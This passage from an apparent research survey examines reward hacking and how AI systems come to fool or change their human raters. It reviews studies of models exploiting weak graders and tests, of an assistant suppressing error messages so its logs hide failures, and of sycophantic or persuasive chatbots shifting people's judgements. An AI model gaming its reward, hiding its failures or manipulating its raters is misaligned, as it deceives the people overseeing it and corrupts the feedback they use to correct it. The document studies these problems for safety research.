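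effect of the channel = false approval with the channel − false approval without it

The effect should be zero before training, because both groups start from the same model. If the channel is responsible for fooling raters, the effect should appear once the model has learned to use it. The unit tests come close to this design, because Krueger and colleagues varied the population size and the interval, each with and without context swapping.

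Different ways of increasing optimization strength have different effects. Taking more samples per question makes a model more likely to find a rare trick, and Deng and colleagues confirmed that it makes hacking start sooner. The number of updates is an incomplete measure of optimization strength because the order of the questions also matters. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, while orderings that the researchers chose with a simulator let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

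Model size is the hardest to interpret, because a more capable model is better at misleading raters and also better at the task. Suppose that a model solves a problem honestly if it can and otherwise tries to pass off a wrong answer as correct. In this invented example, raters approve every correct answer:

| Model | Problems solved, out of 100 | Chance that a wrong answer convinces the rater | Wrong answers approved, out of 100 problems |
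|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Medium | 40 | 60% | 36 |
| Large | 90 | 80% | 8 |

The false positive rate, in the third column, rises steadily with capability. The number of wrong answers that raters approve rises and then falls, because the large model is seldom wrong. A study that reported only one of these measures could give the wrong impression of how the danger changes with capability. On harder problems, where even the large model often fails, the number of approved wrong answers might still be rising.

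Experiments that vary the difficulty of the task or the trick are consistent with this account. Roth and colleagues made their games harder by allowing fewer guesses or adding more pieces, and in most models and games the hack rate rose with each level of difficulty. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied the difficulty of the trick by training a model on mathematics problems that came with a hint. When the hint gave the answer directly, the model reached almost the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took longer with each additional inference needed to decode the hint, up to three. In the reading task from the study with human raters, restoring the missing stories made it possible to succeed honestly, and accuracy rose.

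### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for reward model over-optimization in 2023. More recent studies track individual rater errors or compare models that have since become common.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a dose-response experiment. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions about medicine and science. A second model, the rater, checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular fact. After every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the rater had newly begun to count as met and measured how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

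| Rater | Subject | New credits rejected by the panel, over the course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Medicine | 39% → 65% |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Science | 63% → 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak rater, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The runs with the weak and strong raters otherwise used the same settings, so the weak rater's errors are a good explanation for the rise. Answer quality also suffered. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak rater peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong rater was still improving at the end.

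Mahmoud and colleagues' figures come from only one run of each configuration, which matters more given the variation that Deng and colleagues found. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, even if each wrong answer is no more convincing than before. The flat results for the strong rater also depend on the standard of comparison. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged them against the criteria, but without the criteria it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%, mostly because the trained model had become long-winded, less relevant and less accurate.

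Studies of model size have produced opposing results. Beigi and colleagues repeated their coding experiment with smaller models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. The models should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, but the simplest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model judged afterwards which answers were hacks.

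| Experiment | Model size, billions of parameters | Share of outputs that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues, programming | 1.5 / 7 / 14 | 8% / 48% / 65% |
| Yao and colleagues, questions about images | 2 / 4 / 8 / 32 | 42.6% / 33.2% / 19.1% / 18.3% |

The difference is probably due to how much skill each trick requires. Exploiting the programming tests takes some knowledge of how they work, which the smallest model may have lacked. Any model can refuse to answer, so greater capability does little to help a model refuse but lets it give a proper answer more often. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. The training algorithm also matters. Under an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase, the hack rate with one algorithm fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but with another algorithm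 it stayed at 67–68%. With the simplest reward, even the largest model gave worse answers than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, also found less of a problem in stronger models. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for combinations of features. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Letting the agents keep revising their programs didn't close the gap between the two scores, and it often made the worst cases worse. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since a weak programmer making an honest attempt may also get each feature right but fail to make them work together. Stronger models probably did better partly because they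 are better programmers.

A comparison within one model family is more informative about the effect of training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and a sibling, R1-Zero, which had gone through additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and calls the result suggestive. It draws no conclusions about model size from hack rates in different models, since the models also differ in training, prompts and design. Before-and-after comparisons like this one can't show which part of the reward caused the increase.

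None of these studies used human raters. The largest related experiment with people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which had 76,977 participants in the UK and used 17 language models to argue about political issues. Larger models tended to be more persuasive when they had received the same further training, and further training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This makes it plausible that people would also approve more wrong answers as model size and training increase, but changing someone's political opinion is different from getting them to approve a wrong answer. No study has yet measured people's approval of wrong answers at several doses, with and without the channel.

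### Whether trained systems seek reward at all

A more basic objection is to the assumption that training produces something like an optimal policy. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that systems trained this way will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his example, such a system would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. If trained systems are not reward optimizers, it may seem wrong to predict their behaviour by asking what would maximize their reward.

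But the prediction about fooled raters requires only that training make rewarded behaviour more common, not that the system want reward. In the repeated dilemma, the policy was a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. Such a policy can't want anything, but the outer loop still made it cooperate because cooperators did better. Turner has since made a similar distinction between seeking reward and finding unintended ways to produce highly rewarded outputs, such as writing the expected test results into a program. Turner regards nearly all the reward hacking observed so far as the second kind and says that the essay was never about that kind.

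Others reject more of the argument. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target of a broad range of learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note to the essay limiting its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. A system that plans using a world model that includes its reward could look for new ways to increase that reward.

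The objection is stronger when circumstances change after training. A chatbot that has only learned a habit of flattering its raters will probably keep flattering people when flattery is no longer rewarded, and it won't look for new ways to influence them. A chatbot that seeks reward might stop flattering people and look for other ways to influence them as soon as it learns that the rules have changed. An incentive diagram of the new situation would predict the reward-seeking chatbot's behaviour immediately, but it would predict the habitual flatterer's behaviour only after more training.

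Beigi and colleagues' results don't settle which kind of system they had trained. Early in training, their model mostly defended hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the output was wrong. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the remaining one. But training continued after the change, and reinforcement of whatever still worked would have produced the same shift in a model that wasn't pursuing reward. To distinguish the two kinds of system, an experimenter would have to stop training, tell the model which loophole still worked, and see whether it switched.

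## Exploiting a rater's errors or changing the rater

A system's wrong answers can win approval in two ways, whether the system seeks reward or has only picked up a rewarded habit. It may write answers that its raters would always have approved by mistake. Or its earlier answers may have changed the raters, for example by making them more trusting, so that they now approve answers they would once have rejected. The false positive rate can be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More time or better tools would help raters with errors they have always made. A developer could replace raters whom the system has changed, but the new raters will still make the errors that everyone makes.

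### Two diagrams

Suppose a rater judges two answers in a row. If the answers can't alter how she judges, the diagram for each one is

decision → answer → belief about that answer → approval → reward

Her trust in the system also affects what she believes, but the system's behavior doesn't affect her trust, so a confident tone is as likely to fool her on the second answer as on the first.

If the answers can alter how she judges, the diagram keeps all these arrows and gains another route to the reward:

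first decision → first answer → trust when the second answer arrives → belief about the second answer → second approval → reward

With or without this extra route, a path runs through the rater's belief about the current answer, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that belief. A graph with a single node called "rater's belief" would look the same whether or not the rater changes. The path criterion distinguishes the two cases only if the graph has a node for the rater's trust at the later time. If the rater changes, a path runs from the first decision through that node to the reward, but if she is fixed, no arrow leads from the system's answers to her trust, so the system can't have an incentive to control it.

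Kasirzadeh and Evans include such a node in their recommender diagram to represent interests that a user's clicks don't reveal. They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their recorded clicks are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A diagram containing only recorded clicks would leave out this difference and any influence the recommender has on it. A diagram containing only a rater's past ratings would have the same gap.

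A flattering reply might put a rater in a good mood and immediately get a higher rating because of it. If she never rates anything else, her ratings are the same whether we say the reply exploited her weakness for flattery or changed her. A reply therefore counts as changing the rater only if it affects how she judges some other output. By this standard, the chatbot that hid booking errors exploited what its simulated users couldn't see, while the one that nudged them towards risky actions changed their mood and therefore their later ratings.

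### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who never changes but sees only part of what the system does. She might read a log file and form a belief about what happened. She then chooses between two courses of events according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the total reward she expects under that belief. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same log, this training favours the policy with the highest apparent value, J_obs, rather than the one with the highest true value, J.

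For any course of events, the rater's errors are

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues average these over everything a policy does and compare the result with a reference policy, for which they use a truly optimal one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation than the reference policy and also a higher apparent value.
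- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation than the reference policy but also a lower true value.

Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps. Their main theorem is that a policy that looks best but isn't optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look best.

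In the worked example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then either stops or tries to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. If it tries, it can let the log record success or failure, or it can suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The true values are 11 for a successful installation, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a failure that appears in the log and −5 for a hidden one. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater somewhat suspects that the assistant is hiding a failure.

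If that suspicion is 50%, such a log looks to her as if it were worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If the installation also succeeds half the time, suppressing errors has

true value: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3

apparent value: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

| Policy | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true / apparent value | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true / apparent value |
|---|---|---|
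| Stop after the drivers | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.86 |

When the installation that follows the drivers has a 50% chance of success, ordinary logging is the best policy, but the rater prefers the policy of suppressing errors, which it overestimates by 1.5 on average through deceptive inflation. When the chance is only 10%, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping looks suspicious, so training favours overjustification, in this case attempting the installation anyway, because a failure at least proves to the rater that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

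Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater's choices and got both results. At these values, suppressing errors should stop benefiting a policy once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, and the trained policies switched behaviour at exactly that point. When the training algorithm was given a correct model of what the rater could see, it still learned to suppress errors with even odds of success. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppression, so it is impossible to infer from the rater's choices how she would value the two separately.

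In all of this, the system exploits the rater's errors without changing her, because Lang and colleagues assume that she is "stateless", so her suspicion stays at 50% however many hidden failures come to light. A real rater would probably learn from those failures, and the trick would no longer earn more reward if her suspicion rose above 5/6. Lang and colleagues also note that the apparent and true values would be equal if she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. Changing the rater can therefore also protect her, and a system that earns reward from her errors may gain by keeping her from changing.

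### Raters whose preferences can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the person as having a state, θ, that the system can change. This state includes everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action affects both the outside world and the person's next θ. The same event can therefore have two different rewards, R_θ and R_θ′, depending on whether the person's state is θ or θ′.

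In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he values being shown one at −100. Once he believes in them, he values each further one at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, the loss and the gain cancel out over two steps, and from the third step on it pays to convert him. His current self would object, and his converted self would be glad. No policy is optimal by both standards, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find fault with all of them, including these five:

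| Judgement that counts | What the optimal system does with Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Favours making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one | Can lock in views that he would have outgrown |
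| The one he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Every self he could become must prefer the system to inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF for language models most resembles judging by Bob's final view, because raters compare outputs after reading them. Training may then favour whatever wins the rater's approval, such as flattery, an air of authority or omitted information. This interpretation counts the rater's belief about the current answer as part of θ, so θ covers both exploited errors and lasting changes to the rater. To separate the two, we still have to ask which parts of θ persist until the next judgement.

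To say that a system has changed someone, one also needs to know what they would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

This baseline is open to dispute. It is often unclear what inaction would be. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. People's views also change without any system, so holding them fixed is different from letting them develop. That is why Farquhar, Carey and Everitt had to try three different defaults in their recommender simulation. Moving someone away from the baseline is also not necessarily bad. The mathematics of Bob's case applies equally to a digital personal trainer that nudges a tired person until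 they become energetic and glad of the nudging, and many people would welcome that influence.

Developers may already have deliberately changed the baseline behavior of hired raters. Hatgis-Kessell (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of bringing people's choices closer to the statistical model that a training algorithm assumes: showing them the quantities in the model, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. To isolate the AI system's effect on raters, an experimenter therefore has to give every group the same instructions and question wording.

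Carroll and colleagues define an incentive similarly to Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the baseline, so their definition includes side effects. An objective that rewards only random behaviour could meet it, because random actions may happen to change people. They chose this broad definition because side effects can also do harm.

Their clickbait example also shows that one output can both exploit an error and change the person who makes it. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned, so later articles get lower ratings. A recommender that maximizes only the current click will choose the headline, while one that also counts later ratings will avoid it. Training without credit for later ratings removes the penalty for losing a rater's trust as well as the reward for winning it.

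### Measuring both effects at once

To measure exploited error and changed raters separately, an experimenter can vary the system that wrote the answers and the raters' previous contact with the trained system. Suppose that raters approve these shares of wrong answers (the numbers are invented):

| Raters | Old system's wrong answers | New system's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed to the new system | 40% | 60% |
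| Exposed to the new system | 50% | 70% |

The new system's wrong answers gain 20 points in both rows. Because the raters within a row are alike, the gain comes from the answers, which are better at triggering mistakes. Exposure adds 10 points in both columns, and since the answers within a column are the same, the raters must have changed.

A study that uses only fresh raters fills in only the top row. It would measure the same 20-point difference whether exposure raised approval by 30 points or lowered it by 30. A company that compared the same users' approval before the new system's release and a year later would see a rise from 40% to 70%, and might attribute all 30 points to more persuasive answers.

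The two effects may not be additive. If exposed raters approved 85% of the new system's wrong answers instead of 70%, exposure would add 10 points for the old system and 25 for the new one. That would suggest that raters had come to trust the new system's style in particular. The experimenter should also include correct answers. If exposed raters' approval of those also rises by 10 points, they have become more lenient in general, but if it doesn't rise, they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

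Because the baseline is disputed, an experimenter has to decide what the unexposed raters should do while the others use the new system. If they do nothing, the exposed raters will also have had more practice and may be more tired. If they spend the same time with the old system, that may change them as well. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers after no contact with either system, 46% after using the old system, and 50% after using the new one. The new system has then raised approval by 10 points compared with no contact, but by only 4 compared with the old system. Both figures are correct, and an experimenter could report both by adding a third group of raters.

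The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. An experimenter needs nearly 100 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 40% from 60% at the usual significance level. Distinguishing 40% from 50% takes nearly 400 per group. Collecting more judgements from the same few raters helps only a little, because exposure varies between people rather than between answers.

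### Experiments on people's later judgements

Researchers have tested parts of this design, mostly the effect of exposure. The cleanest example is a face-judging task in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with each array shown for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Trained on accurate labels with the same slight bias, it kept the bias at 3 points, but trained on random labels with that bias, it labeled every array "more sad".

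A new group then judged 150 arrays alone and 300 more with the biased network. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer first, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. With the network, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block. Since they gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same array, the shift must have come from its earlier answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person also became more biased, but by less.

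This is a change in the rater, as in the second diagram, at least for one session. Participants judged faces and didn't grade the network, but someone who has picked up its bias will agree with more of its mistakes.

Contact with an AI system doesn't always have a lasting effect on judgement. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 80 people discuss news headlines and images with an AI system. Their accuracy at telling real items from fake ones rose from about 60% to 90% during the discussions, then returned to 60% on new items without help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the same researchers found that performance improved by 21% with AI help, but unaided performance on new items declined by 15.3% over time. The AI system was meant to help in these studies, so if contact with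 it caused the decline, people probably came to depend on it. A rater who relies on an AI assistant to check answers might lose skill in the same way, without any deception.

Changes in opinion about particular questions can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 study, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings and four with a control chatbot. Ratings moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations across measures, and two weeks later the shift was 1.0 to 2.1. Participants didn't notice the persuasion attempt and found both chatbots equally convincing. But their ratings of the control scenarios didn't change, which suggests that the chatbot altered their views of specific cases more than their general way of judging. The general way of judging matters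 more for fooled raters, because they seldom see the same answer twice.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found, in a much larger sample, that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in people's opinions remained a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about a political issue. The opinions measured were again about the issue discussed, and the model had instructions to persuade.

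Trust is closer to what a rater carries from one answer to the next, and the results on it are mixed. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, both to be capable and moral. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI system made people more likely to choose it over a human the next time, though they made that choice immediately afterwards. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. They stated this preference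 after one short trial of each system, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic system had changed anyone.

People can become stricter raters after longer contact with a system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 1,996 people for a month and collected about 37,600 ratings on each measure. Relationship-seeking models were more engaging and likeable on average than relationship-avoiding ones, but their appeal faded as people kept using them. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve later. In the two-by-two table, the bottom row would then be lower than the top one, and fresh raters would rate the system higher than its regular users do.

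*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that contact with a manipulative AI agent lowered people's trust in AI in general, whether or not the interface had warned them about its tactics. However, the researchers measured this trust after telling everyone what the agent had been trying to do, so the explanation alone could have caused the drop. The warnings had a clearer effect. People who received them rated the agent as less ethical and less reliable, and they still rated its advice lower than the unwarned group did after both groups had heard the explanation.

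These experiments show that an AI system's outputs can affect people's later judgements, but not that any system learned to use this effect. None of them trained a system to win later approval by changing people's judgement. In the face experiment, the network learned from the first group's answers, and its training did not reward it for its effect on anyone else. Even if Glickman and Sharot had retrained it on the answers it had biased, a growing bias would not have shown an incentive. Each new network would only have been copying labels that people had already given, and noise in those labels is enough to make a network exaggerate their bias.

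*The Levers of Political Persuasion* comes closest to testing whether a system will learn to change its rater. Its researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. On open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points. Optimizing for opinion change therefore produces more of it, but here the researchers chose that goal. A system trained on approval would have to learn that changing people leads to better ratings later. Systems have learned this in simulations, such as the one with the recommender that polarized its readers, but there the programmers wrote the rule by which users change.

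To test with real people whether a system has learned to change its raters, an experimenter could start from two of the four training runs suggested for a chatbot, the one with an open channel and the one with fresh raters. New groups of people would each spend the same amount of time with one of the two resulting systems, then judge the same wrong answers. If contact with the open-channel system raised approval by 10 points and contact with the fresh-rater system raised it by 9, nearly all of the change would be a side effect of the answers. If the figures were 10 and 2, the open-channel system would probably have learned to change its raters because training rewarded it for doing so.
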